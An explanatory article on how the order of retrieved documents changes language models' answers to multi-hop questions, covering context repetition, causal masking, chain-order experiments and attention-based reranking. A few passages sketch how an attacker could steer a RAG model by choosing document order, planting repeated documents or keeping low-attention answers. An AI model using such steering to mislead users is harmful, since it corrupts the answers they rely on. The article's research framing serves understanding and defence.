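# How the order of retrieved documents can steer multi-hop question answering

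## Multi-hop questions and the order in which a model reads documents

A multi-hop question is one whose answer requires linking facts from two or more documents. One document is usually enough to answer where a named person was born, but if the question identifies the person only as the founder of a certain firm, the reader needs a second document to find out who the founder was. According to *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023), the number of hops is the number of separate contexts the reasoning needs, not the number of inference steps.

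Language models increasingly answer multi-hop questions from documents retrieved by a search system. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) lists multi-hop reasoning and retrieval-augmented reasoning among nine main paradigms in the field, and describes the hops as a sequence in which each intermediate result feeds the next. The model receives the documents as one long string of text, so they have to be put in some order. Ideally the answer would be the same in any order, because the facts are, but scores can change by large amounts when only the order changes. An attacker could also set the order on purpose. Order sensitivity is a change of answer when the same documents come in another order. Steering is deliberate influence on the answer or on the reasoning path, which is the sequence of intermediate facts a system uses to reach its answer.

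### The Orla lamp

One invented example is the question "In which country was the founder of the firm that makes the Orla lamp born?" A search returns five short documents, all true.

- A: Brandt makes the Orla lamp.
- B: Ida Sorel founded Brandt.
- C: Sorel was born in Malta.
- X: Keller made the Orla lamp until 1970.
- Y: Keller's founder was born in Austria.

The answer is Malta. A, B and C are supporting documents (also called gold documents in papers), which each contain one of the facts needed to answer the question. X and Y are distractors, which are retrieved but not needed. Brandt and Ida Sorel are bridge entities: a reader finds each of them in one hop and needs it to start the next. Chain order is the order in which the inferences depend on one another, here A, B, C. Reverse order is C, B, A.

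Together, the distractors form their own path from the lamp to Keller to Keller's founder to Austria, and every statement in it is true. Only the present tense of "makes" in the question rules it out. If a system answers "Austria", checking each document for truth would not catch the mistake.

### Who sets the order

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system fetches documents and puts them into a language model's prompt so that the model can use them to answer, rather than relying on memory alone. It works in roughly five steps.

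1. Query. The system turns the user's question into a search query. Some systems pass the words on unchanged. Others split the question ("who makes the Orla lamp?", then "who founded Brandt?") and search once for each part, which already fixes the sequence in which batches of documents arrive.
2. Retriever. A search program scores the documents in a collection for relevance to the query and returns the best few, highest score first. The scoring method sets the order here, and the people who wrote the documents influence it through their wording.
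3. Reranker. Many systems run a second model over this short list, which scores each document again and sorts the list afresh.
4. Prompt. Code written by the system's developer pastes the documents into the prompt one after another. The developer can keep the ranking, turn it round, cut it short or group the documents by sub-question.
5. Answer. The model processes the prompt in the order it was given and generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

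Relevance ranking is not designed to put documents in chain order. Document C mentions neither the lamp nor Brandt, so a retriever that matches the wording of the question will probably rank it low, perhaps below both distractors, even though it contains the answer. A plausible ranking is X, A, Y, B, C. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models* that common retrieval methods do not guarantee a suitable order. Systems that split the question into ordered sub-questions can come closer by joining the results in that order. This puts the supporting documents in chain order, but with a lot of other text between them, as Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) observe in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*.

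Developers will find conflicting advice on where to place relevant documents in the prompt. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, suggested reranking to move them towards the start. Huang and colleagues strongly recommend placing them near the end. Both groups based their advice on measurements, but they tested different models and different kinds of question.

### What the causal mask does

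Many of the best-known language models use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Attention is the operation by which the model mixes information from other tokens into its internal encoding of the current one.

Suppose the prompt contains A, C, B and then the question. When the model encodes "Sorel was born in Malta" in C, it has already read that Brandt makes the lamp, but nothing has connected Sorel with Brandt. Reading B afterward does not change the encoding of C. In chain order, C comes after B, so the encoding of "Sorel" can include the fact that Sorel founded Brandt, the firm that makes the lamp.

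| Order in the prompt | Tokens of B can draw on | Tokens of C can draw on | Answer tokens can draw on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| A, C, B | A, B, C | A, C | A, B, C |
| C, B, A | B, C | C | A, B, C |

The last column shows why reverse order is harder but not impossible. The model can't link the facts in the natural direction as it reads the documents. But the answer tokens come after every document and can attend to all of them, so the model can still link the three facts. Writing out its reasoning before answering also helps, because later steps can attend to each written step ("Sorel founded Brandt").

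The mask alone doesn't determine how large the effect should be, though, because the model can also make the inference backwards. In the order C, B, A, the tokens of B can pick up from C that Brandt's founder came from Malta, and the tokens of A can then pick this up from B. If the question comes before the documents, chain order has a clear advantage. The model can follow the link from the lamp to Brandt and then from Brandt to Sorel, whereas in reverse order it has to keep track of every birthplace until a later document shows which one matters. If the question comes after the documents, this advantage mostly disappears, and habits learned from ordinary text may account for more of any preference. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) report a preference for chain order in logic problems and leave both explanations open, left-to-right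 generation and a bias learned from the training text.

Liu and colleagues ran two relevant tests, though on questions that need only one document. In the first, repeating the question before and after the documents hardly changed how accuracy varied with position. The second included encoder-decoder models, which encode the prompt bidirectionally, without the mask, and so can use later documents when encoding earlier ones. The accuracy of one such model, Flan-UL2, varied by only 1.9 percentage points between the best and worst positions of the answer when the prompt was no longer than its training texts. On longer prompts, its accuracy became sensitive to position.

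### Order, position and distance

Three properties of a prompt are easy to confuse. Relative order is the order in which the supporting documents appear. Absolute position is where a document appears in the whole prompt. Distance is how much other text separates the supporting documents. The lamp documents can vary in all three.

| Prompt | Relative order of A, B, C | Places they occupy | Distractors between them |
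| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C, X, Y | chain | 1, 2, 3 | none |
| X, Y, A, B, C | chain | 3, 4, 5 | none |
| A, X, B, Y, C | chain | 1, 3, 5 | one in each gap |
| C, B, A, X, Y | reverse | 1, 2, 3 | none |

Separating these properties in an experiment takes some care. In the top and bottom rows, the supporting documents fill the same three places with the same gaps, but reversing their order also moves C, which holds the answer, from third place to first. Spreading documents out likewise changes the position of at least one of them. So you can rarely tell from a single pair of prompts which property caused a difference in the answers.

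Early work on document order looked at the position of a single useful document. Liu and colleagues took 2,655 real Google queries, gave models 10, 20 or 30 documents, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. With 20 documents, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the useful document came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no documents, it scored 56.1%, slightly better than with the useful document in tenth place. The U-shaped relationship between position and accuracy became known as "lost in the middle". It persisted when the researchers shuffled the other documents and told the model that the order was random.

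The curve varied between models. In the same 20-document test, Anthropic's Claude-1.3 scored between 55.9% and 60.1% wherever the relevant document was placed. *HELMET* (2024), which tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally favoured text near the end, and that on long inputs they often did better with text in the middle than at the start. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports that much of the loss in the middle disappeared after training on questions whose evidence could be anywhere in a long text. These results suggest that position matters, but that its effect depends on the model and the length of the input. Each of Liu and colleagues' questions needed only one document, so their results don't show whether the relative order of supporting documents matters.

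The premise-order study by Chen and colleagues addresses relative order, but with one-line rules instead of documents. They generated logic problems from rules of the form "if X, then Y", with proofs that needed 4 to 12 rules, and presented the rules in proof order, in exact reverse, and in three orders in between. An answer counted as correct only if the whole proof was valid. All four models did best in proof order. On proofs of 12 rules with no distracting rules, GPT-4-turbo fell from 96.5% in proof order to 84.0% in reverse, and Google's PaLM 2-L fell from 88.0% to 57.5%.

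GPT-4-turbo scored lower on an order that loosely followed the proof (76.0%, its lowest score) than on the reverse order, which fits the idea that models can use a clean backwards chain. The models' most common error was to invent a fact. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to apply rules in the order they appear in the prompt, so that when the next rule did not yet apply, the model supplied what was missing. In the lamp example, a model would make this error if it reached Y early and filled in Keller as the maker.

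They also reordered the sentences of 220 grade-school arithmetic problems, and GPT-4-turbo's accuracy dropped from 94.1% to 85.0%. That drop is closer to a bad case than an average one, because they searched for orders that made a model fail and chose from the problems where they found one.

Distance is the most recent of the three to be studied on its own. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) extended the position problem to multi-hop questions, where several documents can be badly placed at once. Huang and colleagues credit the paper with finding that models also do worse when the pieces of information they need are further apart.

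### Three datasets and two measures

Three collections of questions built on Wikipedia recur in experiments on document order. Yu and colleagues used all of them.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 112,779 questions that crowd workers wrote while looking at pairs of paragraphs. A typical question is "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" One paragraph names the player, Buddy Hield, and another gives his team, the Sacramento Kings. This is a bridge question, and Hield is the bridge entity. The dataset also contains comparison questions, such as "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?", where a reader looks up each band separately and compares them. About 80% of the questions are bridge questions and 20% are comparison questions, according to *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop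 QA* (2023). In the standard setting, each question comes with two supporting paragraphs and eight distractors, in shuffled order.

In a comparison question, neither lookup depends on the other, so the documents have no chain order. If a model changes its answer when the documents about the two bands swap places, a missing bridge can't be the reason. The right paragraphs are also much harder to find for bridge questions. When Yang and colleagues had their baseline system search all of Wikipedia for paragraphs, its rate of exact answers fell from 43.4% to 19.8% on bridge questions, but only from 48.6% to 43.9% on comparison questions. A comparison question usually names both things it asks about, while a bridge question leaves one out, which is the problem with document C.

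*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduces 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset of 192,606 questions generated from templates. One question is "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?" The distributor is Summit Entertainment, and its founder is Bernd Eichinger. Each question comes with its reasoning path written as triples, such as (La La Land, distributor, Summit Entertainment), so researchers can check the path as well as the answer. Some questions combine a chain of facts with a comparison, for instance by asking which of two films has the older director.

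*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, each with 20 paragraphs. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" takes three hops: he died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Some questions branch, with a third lookup that depends on two independent ones, and those two can be done in either order.

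Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue because many earlier multi-hop questions had shortcuts. They cite a HotpotQA question about a certain author's famous satirical novel. The paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without working out who the author is. In their argument, a model that gets each hop right with probability *p* gets all *k* hops right with probability at most *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. If it can skip to the last hop and succeed with probability *r*, the shortcut works better whenever *r* is larger than *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. With *p* = 0.9 and three hops, reasoning through every hop succeeds at most 73% of the time, so a shortcut that works 80% of the time is better. They filtered their questions to make *r* small. A model that needs only the document for the last hop doesn't have to connect documents, so reordering them can't disrupt that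 step. Finding no effect of order on questions with shortcuts is therefore weak evidence that order doesn't affect multi-hop reasoning.

All three datasets are still in use. *KGCaRe* (2026) tests on HotpotQA, *ConRAG* (2026) describes MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) evaluates on MuSiQue's 2,417 answerable development questions.

Researchers mostly score answers in two ways. Exact match gives 1 if the answer is the same as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision *P* is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, recall *R* is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer, and

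F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If the reference is "Barack Obama" and the model answers "President Barack Obama", then *P* is 2/3, *R* is 1 and F1 is 0.8, while exact match is 0. On the lamp question, "Malta" scores 1 on both measures and "Austria" scores 0. "Malta, Europe" scores 0 on exact match and 0.67 on F1, so a change of phrasing between two document orders can look like a change of answer. Neither measure shows how the model reached its answer.

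Averages can also hide order sensitivity. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in each of two document orders, but gets only 50 right in both. Its accuracy is the same in each order, but 10 questions went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. To detect this, researchers need to measure the flip rate, which is the share of questions whose answer changes at least once over a fixed number of orders.

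## Every order of the same supporting documents

The flip rate depends on how many orders a researcher tries, and with only a few documents, a researcher can try them all. Yu and colleagues did this with 200 two-hop, 200 three-hop and 200 four-hop questions from MuSiQue. They removed every distractor, leaving only the supporting documents in each prompt. Each question had 2, 6 or 24 possible orders, depending on its number of hops, so each model gave 6,400 answers in total.

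The experiment used four small open models, all released in 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. It compared F1 for each question's best order, its worst order and the average over all orders. The best orders beat the worst by at least 10 points on every model, and the gap grew with the number of hops, reaching 26 points. Distractors can't explain the gap, because the models received only supporting documents.

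Yu and colleagues give the example of a MuSiQue question about a work called *The Lost Thing*, shown with its documents in both orders. The model does better when document 1 comes before document 0. They call a prompt a "misordered context" when its document order leads a particular model to do badly on a particular question. That order need not be the reverse of chain order.

### What the gap measures

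Yu and colleagues ranked the orders by the probability the model gave to the correct answer. For example, if the correct answer is "Malta" and its probability is 0.7 when the documents are in the order A, B, C but 0.2 when they are in the order C, B, A, then A, B, C ranks higher. F1 is a separate score for the text the model generates.

This ranking requires the correct answer, which a system in use doesn't have. A developer who shuffles the documents at random will get about the mean over all orders, so perfect ordering could add only the difference between the best orders and that mean. The full gap is better read as a rough upper bound on how much order can matter for these questions. The bound is rough because the order with the highest probability doesn't always produce the answer with the highest F1.

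Some of the gap also comes from picking extremes. If a model had an independent 0.8 probability of answering a question correctly in each order, no order would be better than another. Yet with two orders, at least one answer would be right 96% of the time and both would be right 64% of the time, so picking the best and worst results afterwards would give a gap of 32 points. With 24 orders, the gap would be more than 99 points. Real answers to one question are far from independent, and ranking by probability is a milder form of selection, so the inflation in the actual experiment must be much smaller. But it also grows with the number of orders, and four-hop questions have twelve times as many as two-hop questions, so some of the growth from 10 points towards 26 could come from selection alone.

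A useful control would keep the order fixed, make 24 harmless edits to the prompt, such as adding a blank line, and pick the best and worst of those by the same rule. If the gap between them were nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst orders, the models would be sensitive to almost any change, not especially to order. Even then, reordering the documents could change a user's answer.

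The result is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that reversing the chain had no consistent effect on average in models without extra training. Gains on some questions can cancel losses on others in an average, but not in a score that uses the best order for each question.

### Repeating the whole context

Yu and colleagues' remedy is to give the model the whole context more than once rather than search for a good order. They call this context repetition, or CoRe, and justify it with a theorem. If a context contains *k* supporting documents, in any order and with any distractors among them, then repeating it *k* times in a row produces a text that contains every possible order of those documents as a subsequence. This means that any order can be obtained by deleting some of the text.

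The proof is to take the first document of the desired order from the first copy, the second from the second copy, and so on. Each copy contains all *k* documents, so the one you want is always there, and each copy comes after the one before, so the sequence is right. For the lamp documents in reverse order, it works like this:

| Copy | Documents in the copy | Document to keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
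| 1 | C, B, A | A |
| 2 | C, B, A | B |
| 3 | C, B, A | C |

Reading down the last column gives A, B, C, which is chain order. This takes at least three copies because C comes before B and B before A in each copy, so no single copy can supply two documents in chain order.

Other starting orders need fewer copies. From A, C, B, for instance, you can take A and B from the first copy and C from the second. Two copies, the number used in most of the experiments, are enough for five of the six orders of three documents and 12 of the 24 orders of four. Even when two copies don't contain the whole chain in order, they contain each single link in the right direction, because the earlier document can come from the first copy and the later one from the second. Yu and colleagues make a roughly similar claim in the abstract of the version they published in April 2025, that certain contiguous segments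 of the reasoning appear in the best order.

However, the theorem holds for every order, including the worst one. Three copies of C, B, A contain A, B, C, but they also contain C, B, A, which is the first copy, and the distractors' path to Austria, with X before Y. The theorem is about strings of documents and doesn't show that a model will use the good sequence and ignore the bad ones.

The causal mask suggests a more direct reason why repetition might help. Every token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. When the model encodes "Sorel was born in Malta" for the second time, it can use the facts that Sorel founded Brandt and that Brandt makes the lamp, wherever they appeared in the first copy. On this account, the model doesn't have to pick out a subsequence, because it processes each document again with all the others in context. Experiments are needed to determine which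 of the two accounts is right and whether either matters in practice.

### Results with two and three copies

For the main tests, Yu and colleagues put the distractors back, added OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and asked the models for short answers without written reasoning. The table gives F1 for three of the nine question types they tested. The last column covers the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA that combine two chains with a comparison.

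| Model | HotpotQA comparison, with 1 / 2 / 3 copies | HotpotQA bridge, with 1 / 2 / 3 copies | 2WikiMultihopQA bridge-comparison, with 1 / 2 / 3 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3 / 46.9 / 50.5 | 61.2 / 66.8 / 70.5 | 34.9 / 65.1 / 68.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.4 / 30.4 / 42.5 | 41.1 / 45.8 / 54.5 | 15.4 / 29.1 / 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0 / 67.0 / 63.4 | 61.7 / 70.3 / 71.6 | 39.5 / 64.5 / 68.0 |
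| Phi-3.5-mini | 26.4 / 23.3 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 49.7 / 59.1 | 35.2 / 36.7 / 23.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.9 / 64.7 / 66.5 | 68.7 / 72.7 / 74.1 | 61.0 / 67.0 / 68.8 |

Llama's rise from 34.9 to 65.1 is the largest gain from a second copy, and it fits the argument about links quite well. A bridge-comparison question needs four documents, but they form two separate chains of two, so two copies are enough to put both chains in the right direction from any starting order. GPT-4o-mini gained less, but with two copies it improved on eight of the nine question types, by 2.5 to 8.2 points.

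The exception for GPT-4o-mini was HotpotQA's comparison questions, where four of the five models lost 2 to 4 points with a second copy of the documents. Scores on bridge questions improved for every model. This is roughly what you'd expect if repetition works by repairing the order, because comparison questions have no chain to repair. The contrast is less clear with three copies. Phi's score on comparison questions rose from 26.4 to 41.4 and Mistral's from 34.4 to 42.5, gains that a better chain order can't explain.

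Yu and colleagues also built an artificial task that deliberately presents facts in the wrong order. A prompt describes ten lists of three numbers through statements such as "381 comes immediately before 512" and, further down, "512 comes immediately before 1021". To find the first number of the list that contains 1021, the model has to go back to 512 and then to 381, against the order of the statements. Without repetition, accuracy was between 0% and 60%, depending on the model. Repetition raised it by 30 to 70 points.

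This result may be weaker support than it looks, because the question comes after the facts. On the first pass, the model can't use the question to tell which number matters. When the facts are repeated, it has already processed the question and can use it to pick out 1021. The gain may therefore come partly from having the question before the facts. This objection doesn't apply to the document tests, where the question came before the documents in every copy.

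In a harder test with retrieval, Yu and colleagues had Llama answer 480 MuSiQue questions, using up to 100 documents per question retrieved from a collection of about 102,000. A second copy still raised F1, from 12.9 to 17.0 on two-hop questions and from 6.7 to 9.1 on four-hop questions, but the system got most questions wrong with or without it.

### How much of the gain comes from order

The most direct evidence comes from another test of every order. Yu and colleagues took 200 questions per hop count and added distractors to the supporting documents, so that every question had five documents and 120 possible orders. They tested each order with and without repetition. For all four open models, repetition helped more in orders that had done worse without it. In the best orders, Mistral and Phi did slightly worse with repetition.

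This pattern is what we would expect if repetition supplies a good order to a model that didn't have one, but regression to the mean would also produce it. If the ranking came from the unrepeated prompts, as the paper's notation suggests, then the worst orders include some that did badly by chance. Almost any change to the prompt would tend to improve those and worsen some of the best. Yu and colleagues attribute the losses among the best orders to distractors, which is also plausible. Ranking the orders with one wording of the prompt and measuring the gains with another would help separate the explanations. Regression can't explain everything, since the average over ordinary questions also rose, but it could exaggerate the difference between bad and good orders.

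In tests of Llama on 2WikiMultihopQA, they also shuffled, reversed, paraphrased or summarised the documents in the second copy. On bridge-comparison questions, Llama scored 34.9 with no second copy, 57.2 with a paraphrased one, 64.8 with a summarised one, 65.1 with an identical one, 66.0 with a shuffled one and 67.1 with a reversed one. So the order within the second copy hardly mattered. This is consistent with the argument about links, because any two copies contain each pair of documents in both directions, however the documents are arranged. It is equally consistent with the simpler idea that reading the documents a second time helps.

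Two other factors confound the gains, and one is absolute position. When Yu and colleagues kept the supporting documents together and moved them through the prompt, repetition helped most in the middle, where Llama and Phi had been weakest. Some of the improvement in the main tests may therefore come from reducing the "lost in the middle" effect rather than from relative order.

The layout of the prompt also affected the results. In the main tests, the second copy of the documents appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation, after a sentence about reconsidering them. On 2WikiMultihopQA's comparison questions, which have no chain order, adding that copy raised Mistral's F1 from 32.9 to 35.7. Moving it into the user's message raised F1 to 50.7, a gain about five times as large. Yu and colleagues suggest this may be because some models had trained mostly on single-turn conversations.

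### Costs, and the effect of repeating distractors

Repetition multiplies the length of the input. The MuSiQue contexts averaged 1,700 to 1,800 words, so three copies came to more than 5,000. Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so doubling the text roughly quadruples that part of the computation. Yu and colleagues list memory and time as limitations, although they consider the time manageable because systems can store and reuse intermediate results. Repeating only the useful documents would take less computation, but identifying them is much of the problem.

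Every copy also repeats the distractors. In the list task, some models, Qwen in particular, got worse again as the number of extra copies rose towards ten. Yu and colleagues then cut the number of lists in Qwen's prompts to six, three and one, which reduced the irrelevant statements. Accuracy fell less with fewer lists, and with a single list it didn't fall at all, even after many repetitions. Phi's bridge-comparison score in the table may be a similar case, since it rose slightly with two copies and then dropped to 12 points below its starting level with three.

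Repeating a claim can also make a model more likely to accept it. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) describes cases where repeating an assertion in a prompt changed a model's answer, and others where repetition failed or its effect levelled off. Context repetition includes no way to distinguish supporting documents from planted ones, so it would repeat an attacker's text as many times as everything else.

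### Evidence from newer models

The gap of 10 to 26 points comes from tests of four small models from 2024. Later studies tested repetition on other tasks, or newer models on other document arrangements, so they provide only indirect evidence about the gap.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated whole prompts for seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, in February and March 2025. When the models didn't write out their reasoning, repetition improved results by a statistically significant amount in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never made them significantly worse. The tests were mostly exam and arithmetic questions. On multiple-choice questions, repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question than after it. Response times didn't increase, except for the Anthropic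 models on very long prompts.

Leviathan and colleagues tested whether the extra length was responsible by padding prompts with full stops to the same length, and accuracy didn't improve. But in *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, filler text such as counting did raise accuracy. The post covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, that had to answer two-hop questions without writing out any reasoning. Their accuracy also rose smoothly as the problem was repeated. Some of the benefit of repetition may therefore come from extra computation before the answer, in which case repetition would help even when the original order was already good.

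The benefit of repetition usually shrinks when models write out their reasoning. Leviathan and colleagues found 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties when they asked models to think step by step. In *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), repeating the question to Qwen2.5-32B raised average accuracy on five benchmarks by 3.09 points when the model was told to answer directly, but by only 0.67 points with default prompts. Similarly, in Yu and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini, averaged over the nine question types, a second copy added 4.6 points of F1 to direct answers and 0.6 to answers with written reasoning. But a second copy raised Llama's bridge-comparison score from 42.2 to 77.6 even with written reasoning.

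One likely reason for the smaller gains is that models repeat the material when they reason at length. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured the share of three-token sequences in seven models' reasoning that also appeared in the prompt. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the share ranged from 20.0% for a Claude model to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B, and it rose with longer prompts. The test used mathematical problems, and the paper treats heavy copying as a fault to train away. But copying could help with document order, because a model that has read C, B, A can write the facts down as A, B, C and then reason from its own version.

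A test on a 2025 model suggests the same. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) compared prompts containing only two supporting documents with prompts that added 16 distractors. With the distractors, Llama-3.1-8B's exact match on MuSiQue fell from 40.5% to an average of 23.3%. Qwen3-8B did at least as well with the distractors as without them when it used its reasoning mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. On another dataset, this mode used about six times as many output tokens as the model's ordinary mode. The experiment varied the positions of the supporting documents but didn't try every order, so a model that copes with distractors may still have a best and a worst order.

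## Documents in chain order, in reverse and far apart

Researchers can try every document order to study a model, but a working system has to use one. A developer might adopt a rule, such as always putting the documents in chain order when the system can work out the chain. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of a rule like this on the 2,417 answerable development questions in MuSiQue.

Their prompts contained up to 20 documents, including distractors, with the question at the end. Each model answered with the supporting documents in the dataset's arbitrary order, in chain order and in reverse chain order. The study covered eight models with a causal mask, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, and five sizes of Google's encoder-decoder model Flan-T5. The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) the eight causal models on MuSiQue's 19,938 training questions. The table gives accuracy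 in percent and changes in percentage points.

| Model | Set-up | Original order | Change in chain order | Change in reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | answer only | 28.59 | +0.74 | −1.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | written reasoning | 36.24 | +2.03 | −2.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | fine-tuned | 58.05 | +1.41 | −2.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | answer only | 36.37 | −0.95 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | written reasoning | 44.60 | −0.25 | −0.62 |
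| Llama 3.1 8B | fine-tuned | 63.51 | +1.24 | −2.11 |
| Flan-T5 XL | no fine-tuning on MuSiQue | 47.33 | +2.19 | −2.44 |

Without fine-tuning, none of the eight causal models' scores changed by more than 2.03 points from the original, and the changes had no consistent direction. When the models answered directly, chain order raised three scores and lowered five, while reverse order raised four and lowered four. Many of these changes could be chance. Qwen's gain of 0.74 points, for example, amounts to 18 questions. If a tenth of all the questions had switched between right and wrong at random, a net change at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time.

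The one clear exception came when Huang and colleagues repeated the test on 5,234 two-hop questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, with only ten short documents per question. Llama 3.1 8B, answering directly without fine-tuning, gained 3.40 points in reverse order and lost 3.19 in chain order.

### What fine-tuning and the mask contribute

After fine-tuning, all eight causal models scored highest with the documents in chain order and lowest with them in reverse. The gap ranged from 2.7 points for the largest Qwen model to 8.1 for the smallest. On 2WikiMultihopQA's inference questions, which might ask for a grandfather when the documents only name fathers, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B scored 11.9 points higher in chain order, although it had never been trained on that dataset. The order of the training documents can't explain these results, because it had almost no correlation with the chain (about 0.001).

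To test the mask's effect, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the models again with the mask removed from the prompt, so that every prompt token could attend to every other. Accuracy rose for all eight models, by 0.5 to 7.8 points. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, rose from 58.05% to 62.96%. The difference in accuracy between chain and reverse order also shrank for every model and disappeared for Qwen2.5 14B. This is good evidence that the mask accounts for some of that difference.

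A mask on the prompt can't account for all of the preference for chain order. Flan-T5 never had one, yet four of its five sizes clearly favoured chain order. Two T0 models, also encoder-decoders, had no such preference. T0's training data is a subset of the Flan data, so Huang and colleagues conclude that the preference came from something else in Flan-T5's training. These results give some support to both explanations that Chen and colleagues left open: left-to-right processing and habits learned in training.

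### Why a small average can hide a large gap

Shifts of two points or less are compatible with the gap of up to 26 points that Yu and colleagues found, because under a fixed ordering rule, gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Four invented questions illustrate this.

| Question | Chain order | Reverse order | Better order | Worse order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
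| 2 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | right | right | right |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |

Accuracy is 50% in both chain order and reverse order, but half the answers change between the two. Choosing the order separately for each question can lower accuracy to 25% or raise it to 75%.

Let *a* be the share of questions that a model gets right only in chain order and *b* the share it gets right only in reverse. Accuracy in chain order minus accuracy in reverse is then *a* − *b*, while the gap between using the better order for each question and using the worse one is *a* + *b*. If 6% of questions need chain order and 4% need reverse, the first difference is 2 points and the second is 10. Accuracies like those in Huang and colleagues' table give only *a* − *b*, so models with very different sensitivity to order could produce the same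 difference.

Other differences between the two experiments could have widened the contrast. Chain and reverse are only two of the 24 possible document orders for a four-hop question, and Huang and colleagues kept the distractors and put the question last.

In the toy table, reversing every chain would change some answers but correct nearly as many as it spoiled, so it would be a poor way to steer a model. It would also require knowing which documents form the chain. Doing consistent damage requires knowing how the particular model reacts to the particular question, probably from trying several orders on that model or a similar one. Targeting a single question is much easier, as the average over other questions doesn't matter. Getting a chosen wrong answer, such as "Austria" for the lamp, is harder because an order can spoil the right answer without producing the chosen one. These are inferences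 from accidental effects, since nobody in the two studies was trying to mislead a model.

Fine-tuned models are somewhat more predictable. Reversing the chain lowered the accuracy of all eight, but only by 1.4 to 4.3 points compared with the original order.

### Using attention to choose an order

Huang and colleagues found a signal of a good order that doesn't depend on knowing the correct answer, unlike the ranking Yu and colleagues used. After a model generates an answer, they measure how much attention the answer's tokens give to each document, averaged over those tokens and over the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) in a layer. If an answer has two tokens that give 30% and 50% of their attention to document C, C scores 0.4 in that layer. The peak is the highest score any document gets.

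The researchers shuffled the documents for each MuSiQue question 20 times and had Qwen2.5 7B answer each version directly. The median peak attention weight was about 29% higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Choosing the answer with the highest peak for each question raised accuracy from 28.6% with the original order to 33.7%. The shuffles with the highest peaks produced right answers almost twice as often as those with the lowest.

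In a repeat of the experiment on 2WikiMultihopQA with ten shuffles per question, the same choice raised accuracy from an average of 42.1% to 49.3% on one set of questions and from 15.0% to 19.4% on another. This comparison is fairer than the one on MuSiQue because the baseline is the average over the same shuffles.

So it's possible, to some extent, to tell good orders from bad ones without knowing the right answer. This takes 10 or 20 runs per question and access to the model's attention weights, which companies selling access to closed models don't usually provide. Someone with that access could presumably keep the answer with the lowest peak instead, but Huang and colleagues used the measure only to improve accuracy. The signal also partly reflects position, since in the orders with the highest peaks, the document for the last hop, which contains the answer, was usually near the end of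 the prompt. A majority vote over the same 20 answers would be a useful comparison because it needs no attention weights.

Measuring a model's attention to each position once and reusing the result for every question takes much less computation. In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much attention a question's tokens give to each document. In the ten models they tested, attention was high for documents at the start and end of the list and low for those in the middle. This U shape disappeared when they removed the punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", so it seems to depend on the model detecting where the list of documents begins and ends.

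Their method, AttnRank, averages these attention scores over a few hundred sample prompts to estimate how much attention the model gives each position. It then puts the retriever's top-ranked document in the position with the most attention, the second-ranked document in the position with the next most, and so on. If a model attends most to position 5, then 1, 4, 2 and 3, the top-ranked document goes last and the second-ranked goes first. The table gives average accuracy over the ten models, with five retrieved documents per question.

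| Order of the documents | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 42.57 | 32.75 |
| Most relevant first | 42.63 | 32.85 |
| Most relevant last | 43.55 | 34.50 |
| Most relevant at both ends | 42.85 | 32.10 |
| AttnRank | 44.72 | 34.72 |

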